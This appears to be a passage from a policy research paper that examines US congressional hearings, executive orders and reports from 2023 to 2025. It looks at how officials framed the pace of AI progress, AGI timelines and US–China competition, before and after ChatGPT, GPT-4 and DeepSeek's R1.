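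There is one account of private talk about AI in the Biden administration. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) quote a passage saying that "regardless of what was said in public", officials' private conversations always came back to China. They credit the passage to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. But it describes conversations that "we had with President Biden's high command", so the speakers are almost certainly the journalists who wrote the article. The passage is good evidence that officials stressed competition when they briefed reporters, though they may have chosen their words for that audience. It doesn't say how soon anyone expected powerful AI.

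### Evidence that costs more than words

People can easily say things they don't believe, so scholars of international relations often give more weight to actions that someone who didn't hold the belief would have good reason to avoid. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min studied more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union pressed Western forces to leave the city. They found that material actions shaped the White House's view of Soviet intentions more than any diplomatic message did, and that private messages were clearer than public ones. Their study measures what persuaded American officials, who could have been wrong about the Soviets.

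Public statements can also carry risk for the speaker. *Introducing the United States Secretary of State (USSOS) Speech Dataset* notes that they may limit what a leader can do later. But a senator who says that AI is moving stunningly fast risks very little, because nobody will hold him to it. In AI policy, the kinds of evidence that carry more risk for officials are budgets, deadlines, legal thresholds and official forecasts.

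**Budgets.** Money spent on preparing for very capable AI can't go to something else, so spending it suggests that somebody takes the possibility seriously. But it is weak evidence that they think it likely. If a programme costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth funding whenever the chance of the loss is greater than C/L. A $50 million programme that would prevent a $10 billion accident makes sense at any probability above 0.5%, so an official could support it while thinking that the accident almost certainly won't happen.

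Budgets also respond slowly. Agencies usually start planning a year's budget about 18 months before that year begins, so a figure published soon after a model's release may reflect beliefs from well before it. And a president's budget request is only a proposal, so a president risks little by asking for money that Congress will probably refuse.

A deadline implies a belief about the pace of AI when the work would be pointless if it came too late. Suppose an order tells an agency to have defences against AI-designed pathogens ready by the end of 2027, because models may be able to design them by then. Whoever set that date presumably thought the danger could arrive around 2028 and that waiting until 2035 would be a mistake. If a later order moved the deadline up to 2026 and cited faster AI progress as the reason, that would be strong evidence that officials had revised their timeline.

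Most deadlines in executive orders are poor evidence of how fast officials expect AI to advance. Order 14179 gave officials 180 days to write an AI action plan, but an order on digital assets that Trump signed the same day also asked for a report within 180 days. Biden's Order 14110 has many deadlines of 90, 180 and 270 days. Deadlines of this length are routine for agency reports, so the one in Order 14179 doesn't show that Trump's advisers expected AI to change a great deal within six months.

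A researcher can check whether officials set an AI deadline out of habit by comparing it with deadlines in orders on unrelated subjects. Only an unusually short deadline, or one tied to a stated capability, is much evidence of what officials believe about the pace of AI. Even an unusual deadline may have a political explanation, such as an election or the end of a president's term.

The reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 is better evidence that its drafters expected AI models to keep growing than a sentence about "rapid speed" would be. The order required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That is about five times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so the drafters were preparing for models larger than any then publicly known.

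The rule still doesn't amount to a timeline. It would have imposed almost no burden if no company had ever crossed the threshold, so someone who thought larger models were merely possible could have supported it. The reporting burden also fell on companies, and people are more willing to spend other people's money than their own. Finally, because the threshold measures computation, a drafter could expect companies to reach 10²⁶ operations within a year and have no opinion about what the resulting model could do. A rule that took effect when a model could carry out AI research by itself would be stronger evidence of what officials expected, especially if the government had to pay for staff to test for that ability in advance.

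Officials can support some expensive measures whether they expect AI to progress quickly or slowly. Export controls on chips, for example, cost American companies sales, but someone who expects slow progress can still support them. A researcher should check for this before using any measure as evidence of what officials believe about the pace of AI.

An order to estimate when AI will reach some level of capability shows that officials think the answer matters, but not what they expect it to be. The order is most useful if the same body later makes a second forecast that readers can compare with the first.

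The public summary of the US intelligence agencies' 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme includes a comparison like this, in a table that sets its main judgements beside those of 2005. In 2005, the agencies judged that Iran could produce enough material for a weapon by the end of the decade if it made faster progress than it had so far. In 2007, they judged that late 2009 was the earliest possible date but very unlikely, and that 2010 to 2015 was more probable. Readers can compare what the agencies believed in each year, and how confidently, without inferring it from the tone of a speech.

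## What did official texts say after ChatGPT and GPT-4?

In the main US texts of 2023 and 2024, no government body compared a new AI forecast with an old one, though the intelligence agencies had done this for Iran. Officials did often discuss how fast AI was moving, and in the months after GPT-4 they mostly gave this as a reason to regulate it. Competition with China became more prominent in late 2024, when different bodies were writing the texts.

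### The first Senate hearing

Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee held its first AI hearing on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Josh Hawley said the hearing couldn't have happened a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". He took this as a sign of how rapidly AI was changing, which is a claim about pace, but his evidence was about public awareness. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 was close to a normal year's progress, while public interest grew far faster. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, said that recent developments might feel sudden to people who had never thought about AI, but that AI wasn't new.

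Other senators compared the speed of AI with the speed of Congress. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said the Senate's purpose was to slow things down and that the government would have to scramble to keep up. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never match the speed of technology, so he wanted an independent agency. These remarks are weak evidence of how fast the two men thought AI was improving, because a technology could outpace Congress without moving very fast. Congress still hadn't passed a national privacy law for the internet.

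The witnesses were more specific. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told the senators that AI was moving "incredibly fast" but that AGI was not close. He suggested "maybe let's say it's 50 years", which sounds more like an illustration than an estimate. When Blumenthal asked about AI that improves itself, Marcus said it could come in two years or in 20. Sam Altman gave no dates. He said the path to AGI "may take a long time" and, near the end of the hearing, that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. A coder who recorded only Marcus's remark about speed might wrongly conclude that he expected AGI sooner than Altman did.

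Altman and Marcus both wanted an agency to license advanced AI. Altman said the licences were meant for AI as it approached AGI, not for what models could already do. Marcus was more worried about harms that had begun to appear, such as chatbots giving bad medical advice. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred rules for particular high-risk uses and told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think the technology needed its own regulator. The disagreement over an agency was therefore not about how quickly AI would advance.

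Senators compared AI with social media far more often than they compared America with China. Blumenthal, Durbin, Graham, Padilla, Welch, Chris Coons and Cory Booker all brought up social media, mostly to say that Congress had failed to regulate it in time. The word "China" occurs eight times in the spoken record, ignoring capitalization, but two of those refer to china shops. None of the other six is part of a statement about which country was ahead. Blumenthal said that threats from adversaries were "very real and urgent" but put off discussing them.

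Altman came closest to making a claim about US–China standing. When Welch asked what could go wrong with a new agency, Altman replied that America had "got to continue to lead", which implies that it was already leading. He warned that rules might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He was asking for regulation, so he was using competition as a reason to design the rules carefully.

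Blumenthal used it in much the same way. That March, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Hawley asked the witnesses whether they agreed. Blumenthal objected to a "flat stop sign" because "we have adversaries that are moving ahead". "Ahead" here means forward rather than in the lead, so he was invoking competition without making a claim about standing. He still wanted licences, testing and legal liability.

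Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, also dismissed a pause, but his reason was that nobody could enforce one. Marcus had signed the letter, though he told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He thought the United States had to continue its research to keep up with foreign rivals, and that the greater danger was releasing a product to 100 million people without outside review. The distinction between research and release is useful because a country can limit the release of its models without falling behind in building them.

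### Five weeks later in the House

The House Science Committee's hearing on 22 June 2023 was much more about which country was ahead. Its chair, Frank Lucas, spoke of rapid progress and said adversaries were narrowing America's lead. As evidence that they were catching up, he cited a Stanford ranking of universities by number of AI papers published, in which nine of the top ten were Chinese. Paper counts measure research volume, and a country can publish more papers without building a better model.

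The committees' responsibilities are a better explanation for the difference than a change in the technology, since the two hearings were only 37 days apart. The Science Committee oversees federal research, where comparisons with other countries are routine, while the Judiciary Committee deals with matters such as liability and civil rights.

### Witnesses' dates and Blumenthal's version of them

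The Senate subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023 and heard testimony from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of that hearing, Bengio said that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others, and had led top researchers, including himself, to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human-level intelligence. They had thought it was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be "within a few years or decades".

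Bengio's statement meets the codebook's test, but it has two weaknesses. He was recalling his earlier estimate, not citing a dated record of it, and "decades" falls within both his earlier and revised ranges. He mainly changed the near end of the range, and he said the shorter possibility of about five years was the one that worried him.

He attributed the change to a new model, but he didn't conclude that any country needed to win. He called for licences, more safety research, and laboratories under multilateral oversight to work on defences against rogue AI. One purpose of that oversight was to reduce the risk of an AI arms race.

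Amodei's main forecast was narrower. He saw a substantial risk that the AI systems he expected in two to three years would be able to fill in all the steps in making a biological weapon that require knowledge not found in textbooks or on Google. He was extrapolating from a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts, which found that existing AI tools could fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably".

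Later in the hearing, Blumenthal summarised the witnesses' views on superhuman AI. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he said. "We're perhaps just a couple of years away." What the witnesses had told him, or told him in reply, was more varied:

| Speaker | Capability | When it might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI that fills in every missing step of a biological attack | 2–3 years |
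| Amodei | Truly autonomous models | Later than that, but perhaps not much later |
| Bengio | Human-level AI | A few years to a couple of decades |
| Russell | AGI | "On the horizon" for many researchers, with no date |
| Blumenthal | Superhuman AI | Perhaps a couple of years |

Blumenthal's figure of a couple of years probably came from the forecast about biology. He had reported that forecast correctly in his opening statement, as an estimate of when the worst biological dangers might appear. When he turned to superhuman AI, he went straight on to viruses, pandemics and toxic chemicals, so he seems to have merged the two subjects. Bengio replied that there was "a lot of uncertainty" and that it could take a couple of decades. Blumenthal's remark is therefore good evidence that he took short timelines seriously, but not that the experts agreed on them.

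He also said that the witnesses' time horizon "would've been thought unimaginable just a few years ago". This describes a change in expectations, but he didn't say whose expectations had changed or give his own earlier estimate, so it isn't a timeline revision either. The senator had just called the pace of AI "unimaginably quick", but his next question was about misinformation and the manipulation of vote counts in the 2024 election, not about China. He explained that nothing focuses the attention of Congress better than an election.

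### China in the July hearing

Hawley was the first to ask the witnesses about China, and his questions were about chips. He asked Amodei where companies made them and what would happen to AI production if China invaded Taiwan. He argued for "decoupling" from China at every possible point in the supply chain. This is competition framing, but it rests on American dependence on Taiwan, which is vulnerable, and doesn't require any belief about whose models were better.

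Amodei answered by arguing from the pace of AI to what competition required. He expected some "very scary applications" of AI within two to three years, but thought it might take five to seven years to move chip production to the United States, so he concluded that the move had to go faster. On his figures, the dangerous applications would arrive by mid-2026 at the latest, while the factories wouldn't be ready until at least mid-2028. Building them somewhat faster would have done little about the first dangers, though it might have helped with later ones.

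He also argued that securing the supply chain would help the United States "maintain its lead", which would give it enough room to impose strict safety standards on its own companies. However, the word "lead" doesn't always refer to countries. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described Anthropic as a company that "aims to lead by example" on safety, and a search for leadership claims would probably count that phrase.

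Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, began a question by saying that the United States was behind the European Union, Britain, Canada and others on online privacy, then asked how it could "keep our position as a global leader in generative AI". Only the second part is a claim about US standing in AI.

Russell made the most detailed comparison of the two countries, after Blumenthal asked who was closest to the United States and whether it was China. Russell thought the closest competitor in basic research was probably Britain. He had visited China's main AGI institutions the month before, and he felt that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat. Chinese developers had mostly been building copies that were not nearly as good as the systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He estimated that state security was the main customer for about 40 of the top 50 Chinese AI start-ups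 at an awards event. These start-ups were very good at recognising faces, voices and the way people walk, but he thought China was not close in areas such as reasoning and planning.

He acknowledged that China had publicly stated its goal to lead the world and was probably investing more public money than the United States, though less private money. His assessment of the models has held up fairly well, since Epoch AI found no Chinese model that surpassed GPT-4 until ten months after the hearing. A direct question about China can therefore produce testimony that makes the race look less close, which a count of mentions would miss.

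In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for legislation. It proposed an independent body to license advanced AI, legal liability for harm, transparency rules and consumer protections. It also proposed export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI technology from China and Russia. Competition had become one part of a mostly regulatory plan, which Congress never enacted.

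### How Biden's order joined speed to leadership

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, opens by describing AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The perils it lists include fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers and risks to national security. It also warns that irresponsible use of AI could "stifle competition", but this refers to competition between companies.

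The sentence about rapid progress "compelling" the United States to lead comes later in the same section. Someone could agree that AI is advancing rapidly and conclude that the country should slow down or negotiate a treaty first. Biden's conclusion also requires a belief about what leading would achieve, such as that whoever builds the best systems will have power over everyone else, or that whoever regulates first will write the rules that other countries copy.

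Biden wrote in the order's second section that American leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", and that it also means pioneering the safeguards for using technology responsibly. He didn't name China or any other rival. A country could meet much of this goal by setting good standards, even if another country had the best model.

Most of the order's best-known instructions fit that reading. Companies had to report on very large training runs and share safety test results, and agencies had to write guidance on testing and on labelling AI-generated content. But Biden also told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to work in the United States, which would help the country stay ahead technically. So the order's leadership goal covered both better rules and better technology, with more weight on the rules.

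President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was his administration's most prominent text on the subject in the year after ChatGPT's release. It contains a claim about how fast AI is advancing, but no timeline and no ranking of countries. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His replacement order (Federal Register, 2025) told three senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

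### The Senate asks about AGI

On 15 May 2024, Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young published a roadmap for AI legislation. They had held nine closed forums with company leaders, researchers and advocates the previous autumn.

The senators acknowledged disagreement over what AGI was and how to tell when someone had built it. They asked the relevant committees to define it with experts' help, work out how likely it was and how dangerous it would be, and develop a policy on that basis. They gave no estimate themselves and didn't quite ask for a timeline, since a committee could call AGI 90% likely without naming a year. Still, this was one of the few times senators treated the future level of AI as something Congress should try to estimate. No committee appears to have published an answer before that Congress ended.

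They were much more definite about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year of non-defence spending on AI. The figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. In 2021 the commission had argued for the spending largely on the grounds of competition with China. That argument therefore predates ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have made the spending easier to defend.

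Blumenthal's subcommittee heard testimony about AGI again on 17 September 2024, this time from former employees and a former board member of AI companies. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, five days earlier. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified about the new model and thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years. That was the earliest timeline he considered plausible, so a coder shouldn't record it as his best guess.

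Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, reported that many people inside the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could be one to three years away. Blumenthal repeated the shorter range as the latest prediction before his committee. This simplification is similar to one Leach noticed from 2023, when Blumenthal dropped a witness's "not yet".

His "couple of years" in July 2023 meant about mid-2025, counting from the hearing, and his "one to three years" in September 2024 meant between September 2025 and September 2027, counted the same way. If anything, his dates moved later. But the first was his own tentative guess and the second was a forecast he was passing on, so the two statements don't establish that he revised his timeline.

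This hearing bears on how officials react to new models because OpenAI had just released one that did better at reasoning, and a witness used it as evidence about how soon AGI might arrive. Blumenthal took up the forecasts because he wanted stronger oversight of companies.

### Speed as a reason to compete

Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 contains one of the most careful official claims about the pace of AI from these two years. It acknowledges that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but says the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". It attributes that progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger collections of training data, and says AI might therefore continue to become more powerful and more general. It gives no date for AGI, but readers can check each of the four causes, which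 they can't do with a remark that progress is stunning.

The drafters then warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it didn't act with "responsible speed", and that giving up America's technological edge would harm national security. The second warning implies that America already had an edge, so it is also a claim about US standing. The drafters used both fast progress and an American lead as reasons to adopt AI quickly.

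The memorandum still made safety part of its argument, and directed the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. Its timing is poor evidence of a reaction to events in 2024, because Biden's order of October 2023 had already called for it. Its drafters would have written something about AI and national security even if o1 had not come out.

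The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further on 19 November 2024. The first recommendation in its annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The details look more like procurement than the secret government laboratory the name suggests. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that makes suppliers fill defence orders first.

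The recommendation sets a goal of leadership but includes no claim about how fast AI was advancing, when AGI would arrive or who was closer to it. The commission also defined AGI unusually strictly, as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Many of the AGI forecasts that witnesses gave Congress were for something easier to build, so they can't be used to infer when the commission expected AGI.

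The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence for the proposal threadbare, and found little in the report to show that China's government was racing to build AGI. This matters because the word "racing" implies a rival. The commission could have argued that the United States should build AGI even if nobody else was trying, but it would have needed a different case, including some account of the dangers. China does invest in AI and says it aims to lead the world in it, but neither amounts to a national programme to build AGI first.

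The Bipartisan House Task Force on AI, with 12 members from each party, published its report in December 2024. Its members argued that because AI was changing rapidly, no law passed that year could be final, and Congress should legislate step by step as it learned more. They also wanted the United States to keep its leadership in AI. They treated speed mainly as a source of uncertainty and didn't estimate when AGI would arrive. Ted Lieu, one of the two co-chairs, has made strong claims about the pace of AI under his own name, but the task force, which needed wording that 24 members could accept, didn't adopt his view as a forecast.

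### The nine texts compared

The table covers the main passages on each belief, not every sentence in each text.

| Text | Pace claim | Timeline | Standing claim | What it supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Hawley, Welch, Marcus | Marcus: AGI in "maybe" 50 years | Altman implied a US lead | Licences, liability |
| House Science hearing, June 2023 | Lucas | None from Lucas | Lucas: US leads, rivals catching up | Research, safety rules |
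| Senate hearing, July 2023 | Blumenthal, Russell | Amodei, Bengio, Blumenthal | Russell: China's models well behind | Licences, testing, secure chip supply |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "Rapid speed" | None | None | Reporting, testing, attracting experts |
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | None on AGI | None, but asked how likely AGI was | Leadership goal only | Research spending, study of AGI |
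| Senate hearing, September 2024 | Saunders, Blumenthal | Saunders: AGI in as little as three years | None in the forecasts | Oversight of companies |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Progress shows "little sign of abating" | None | US has an edge to lose | Faster government use, testing |
| US-China Commission report, November 2024 | None in the AGI proposal | None | Leadership goal only | AGI programme |
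| House task force report, December 2024 | AI is changing rapidly | None | Leadership goal only | Step-by-step legislation |

Officials kept making claims about the pace of AI, in all four texts from 2023 and in three of the five from 2024. Dated forecasts came from witnesses from the start, so they did not shift to witnesses from officials. Blumenthal was the only official in these passages to attach a date to very advanced AI, and he took his dates from testimony.

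The idea that pace claims became reasons to compete fits the national security memorandum best. On a generous reading, it also fits Lucas's opening statement and Biden's 2023 order. It doesn't fit the other six texts. In the three Senate hearings, speed was mainly an argument for regulation, although Amodei also used it to argue for American chip factories. The roadmap raised questions about AGI but took no position on how soon it would come. The House task force used speed to justify gradual law-making, and the US-China Commission proposed a race without making a pace claim.

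The texts of late 2024 sound more competitive than those of mid-2023, but different institutions wrote them. A memorandum on national security and a report by a commission on China were always likely to discuss rivals. Only Blumenthal's subcommittee allows a direct comparison between the two years, because its chair and subject stayed the same. In September 2024, Blumenthal was still asking how soon AGI might arrive and who would oversee the companies building it.

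## What did official texts say after DeepSeek's R1?

In 2025, US officials mostly took DeepSeek's R1 as a sign that China was close behind. Some speakers also pointed out that American companies could use its cheaper methods. In the main passages of these texts, nobody cited R1 as a reason to expect AGI sooner. Witnesses at several hearings did give short timelines, but members usually asked about something else.

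### Before R1 could have mattered

Officials were already presenting AI as a contest before R1 came out. On 14 January, six days before its release, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on the infrastructure the US needs to be economically competitive in AI, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

President Trump signed Order 14179 on 23 January, so soon after R1's release that it was unlikely to be a response. In the text printed by the Federal Register, he made a claim about US standing, that the country "has long been at the forefront" of AI innovation, and then set a goal of dominance. He gave no rate of progress, date or level of capability. He also didn't mention China or DeepSeek, and the threats he named were domestic: his predecessor's policies and "ideological bias" in AI systems. An order prompted by a Chinese model would probably have mentioned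 a foreign competitor.

### How close was China?

On 8 April, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing entirely about DeepSeek. Its chair, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called R1 "the first non-American reasoning AI model". He worried that a Chinese company could now do what only American companies had done.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of the witnesses, said he was stunned by how fast China had caught up, according to Hendrix's transcript. His written testimony used "China Has Caught Up" as a heading (Thierer 2025). Ten months earlier, he had told another committee that American companies were "firmly in the driver's seat". The belief he revised was about US–China standing; the same kind of evidence about the pace of AI would show a timeline revision. His recommendations are weaker evidence of a change, because he had argued for light regulation of technology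 for years.

Others on the same day saw R1 as confirming what they already thought. Lofgren (2025), the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that members in the previous Congress had understood the threat to American leadership, and that it was now "plain as day". Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said China had progressed steadily for most of a decade.

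The speakers disagreed about how close China was. These are the estimates from that hearing, from a House Energy and Commerce hearing the next day, and from a report that the House Select Committee on China published a week later:

| Source | Date | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | 8 April | DeepSeek's models of December 2024 matched American ones from mid-2024 |
| Tim Fist, Institute for Progress | 8 April | About six months behind in models, perhaps two years in chips |
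| Representative Darrell Issa | 8 April | Less than a year behind |
| Thierer | 8 April | "Neck-and-neck" |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | 9 April | "Very close behind us" |
| Select Committee report | 16 April | Probably about three months behind |

Allen's comparison fits DeepSeek's earlier V3 model better than R1, because no American company had released a reasoning model by mid-2024. He also told the subcommittee that it wasn't fair to say China was in the lead. CSIS published Allen's written testimony, *DeepSeek*, with a summary that refers to "China's growing edge", so a coder who relied on the summary would get his view wrong.

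Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked all four witnesses whether China had already passed the United States. Thierer said the race was neck and neck, Allen said China was not ahead, Fist put the American lead at six months, and Julia Stoyanovich of New York University objected to the idea of a cold war over AI. Subramanyam said he agreed with much of this, then concluded that "we are neck and neck right now". Like Blumenthal with his "couple of years" in 2023, he reduced a range of expert views to one of the more alarming ones, but this time the subject was China's position.

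The House select committee went further, opening its report with the judgement that the American lead was likely closer to three months, not the "often-cited 18 months", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The 18-month figure came from others, so the difference doesn't show that the committee had revised its own estimate.

The committee's figure of three months is a reasonable estimate of how far R1 was behind the frontier in January. On the index that Epoch AI later built, R1 was 3 points behind OpenAI's o1, which is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's rate of 15 points a year. But OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, the day the committee published its report. R1 was more than 7 points behind o3, or almost six months at the same rate. Unless another Chinese model had overtaken R1 by then, the committee's figure was already out of date.

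Allen had warned of something like this. He compared American progress to a staircase and said DeepSeek had caught up while the United States was on a flat part. He expected the next generation of chips and models to reopen the gap.

How much a lead is worth also depends on how fast the technology improves. Fist wanted export controls to stretch the American lead in chips from two years to five, and he cited Moore's law, the long-running trend of rapid chip improvement. If performance doubles every two years, a two-year lead means chips twice as good, while a five-year lead means chips almost six times as good. His case for controls therefore included a belief about the pace of hardware rather than the pace of AI.

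### Cheaper progress, but for whom?

On 8 April, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chaired the full committee, asked whether DeepSeek had really developed its models for $5.6 million. Thierer said nobody could verify the figure. Allen believed it, but only as the cost of the final training run. He compared it to the cost of the one drug trial that succeeds. He estimated that DeepSeek had spent hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on its computing infrastructure and the experiments that preceded that run.

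Allen added that DeepSeek's advantages in cost came entirely from its algorithms and model design, which American companies could now copy. Fist said that they were already doing so. Obernolte told the subcommittee that a new open model from Google reportedly achieved 98% of R1's performance at 3% of the cost. (The transcript calls it "Gemini three", but he must have meant Gemma 3, because Gemini 3 didn't exist yet.)

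The speakers used these remarks to reassure the subcommittee about America's position. The remarks also come close to an argument about pace, since American companies with far more chips should be able to build better models sooner if they adopt DeepSeek's methods. But none of the speakers said that AI as a whole would now advance faster.

DeepSeek was also accused of *distilling* OpenAI's models, which means training its own model on their answers. Obernolte saw a "silver lining" in reports of this because they suggested that China still depended on American innovation. He had a point, since a company that learns from the leader's models can shorten its lag but will struggle to overtake the leader that way.

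The House Select Committee on China treated the same alleged conduct mainly as a crime to prevent. Its announcement, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), also accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and manipulating information to suit the party. These charges would be serious even if R1 had been a poor model.

One of the committee's recommendations may be about pace. The committee wanted the government to expand export controls and enforce them better, and also to "prevent and prepare for strategic surprise related to advanced AI", according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. A strategic surprise could be another Chinese model like R1 or an unexpected jump in what AI can do, whoever builds it, so the phrase is at most a mixed claim.

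Fist wanted to prepare for both kinds. He complained that Washington's first reaction to DeepSeek relied on the company's own account of its models. He proposed a team of technical experts, ideally in the AI Safety Institute at NIST, to test Chinese models and warn officials of what was coming. He said R1 had caught many policymakers by surprise but needn't have, because the research was already public.

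### Where was o3?

OpenAI had announced o3 a month before DeepSeek released R1, so everyone who prepared for these hearings could have seen o3's results. Those results were also stronger evidence about the pace of AI than R1, which hadn't advanced the frontier.

R1 was the subject of a congressional hearing and an investigative report, but o3 barely appears in official texts. Order 14179 doesn't mention o3. Nor did anyone at the hearings on 8 and 9 April, at least in the opening statements and the questions from the first ten members on the first day and the first 14 on the second.

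Helen Toner of CSET mentioned R1 in her May testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee. She listed it with Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7, Grok 3 and Llama 4 as leading systems, to explain what "frontier AI" meant. She didn't use it as evidence for the company heads' forecast of AGI within two to five years.

Witnesses sometimes described the kind of progress o3 represented without naming the model, so a search for its name would miss these descriptions. Schmidt told the Energy and Commerce Committee that people think of AI as ChatGPT, but that it was now "a reasoning and planning system that we have never seen before".

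### One forecast in one hearing

Readers can trace a forecast from the witness to the committee through Schmidt's testimony on 9 April, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025).

Before the hearing, Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the committee, had heard Schmidt speak at the Library of Congress about *Genesis*, his book with Henry Kissinger, and wanted all of Congress to hear him. In his opening statement, Guthrie summed up what he had learned as "the U.S. versus China, and who will win the war for AI". He thought this was as important as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency. He also thought America had the talent and money to win but needed more energy and the right regulation.

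Schmidt then testified that AI was "underhyped". He expected AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students within the next year. He said some people thought human-level AI was three to four years away, and "we believe, as an industry" that superintelligence could come within a decade. A coder should record the timeline for human-level AI as reported and the one for superintelligence as Schmidt's own, since he included himself in "we". Schmidt also said that it was crucial for America to get there first, and that DeepSeek's unexpected success showed China had "arrived into the competition".

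Schmidt mentioned R1 and superintelligence within a minute of each other. In his view, R1 raised the chance that China would build superintelligence first, but he didn't say that it would make superintelligence arrive sooner.

Guthrie thanked him for a "sober assessment". He asked how AI could help solve climate change, what Europe had done wrong, and what China might do with AI militarily. On the military question, he cited an article in which Schmidt had argued that the next five to ten years would decide which country gained the upper hand. That is also a time limit, but for the contest between countries, not for AI reaching a certain level.

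None of the first 14 members to ask questions, including Guthrie, asked why Schmidt expected superintelligence within a decade or whether the other witnesses agreed. At least ten of them asked about electricity or the grid, partly because the committee oversees energy policy and the hearing was about AI's demand for power. The forecast was still relevant to that subject. Schmidt and Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama agreed that small nuclear reactors were the right answer, and Schmidt said that the "fast" time for approving one was considered to be 12 years. At that pace, a reactor entering the process that day would be approved in 2037, two years after his outer date for superintelligence. Schmidt wanted much faster approval, but neither he nor Palmer compared the two dates.

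Palmer had said that China would become "the superpower" if it won. Schmidt asked him whether he would act now if he knew that within five years China could launch cyberattacks that America could not defend against. Palmer said he would, then moved on to refining rare earth elements.

David Turk, who had been deputy energy secretary under Biden, drew another conclusion from the same testimony. When Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, asked about risk, Turk agreed that AI was underhyped, if anything, and argued that government experts in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons should have to test powerful models before companies released them. He also wanted America to win the race.

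The printed record also misattributes a claim about pace. It puts a question that begins by citing "the fast pace of the progress" in AI under the name of Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, who then answers it. The speaker was almost certainly Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, so an automated count would credit a congressman's claim to a witness.

Two months later, Guthrie told one of his subcommittees that the full committee had held a hearing on the "existential opportunities and risks" of AI, presumably meaning this one (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *AI in the Everyday*, 2025). His remark shows that he took the stakes seriously. But the hearing can't have convinced him that the contest with China was the main point, because he had decided that before Schmidt testified.

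### May and June

Toner used her forecast to support two policies. She told the Judiciary subcommittee that the government had equally critical interests in protecting American companies' trade secrets and in monitoring what those companies were building, and she argued that it could pursue both at once. Protecting trade secrets would help to preserve the American lead, while monitoring would make sense even if China had no AI industry.

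Sam Altman, one of the company heads whose forecasts she cited, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May. The answer that made headlines was about the size of the American lead, not when AGI would arrive.

On 4 June, Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, opened an Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on AI in communications. He said DeepSeek's model had shown China's advances and that the United States had to maintain its leadership, which in his view called for light regulation.

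Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, used a claim about AI's pace to support the opposite policy. House Republicans had just passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Matsui said the country shouldn't have one "when AI is developing rapidly and spreading to all parts of our lives". Officials were therefore still using speed to argue for regulation in 2025, but Matsui's party no longer controlled either chamber and so didn't set the agenda.

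### The Action Plan and Biden's order

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July. The plan opens with a race for global dominance in AI, and most of it is about removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it contains more about dangerous capabilities than this emphasis suggests.

Neither the plan nor Biden's Order 14110 gives a date for AGI. The plan does say that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including in cyberattacks and in the development of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. This is a claim about pace because it links a level of capability to a time, but the time is too vague for a timeline. The claim is more specific than Biden's phrase "rapid speed", since readers could later check whether such risks had appeared.

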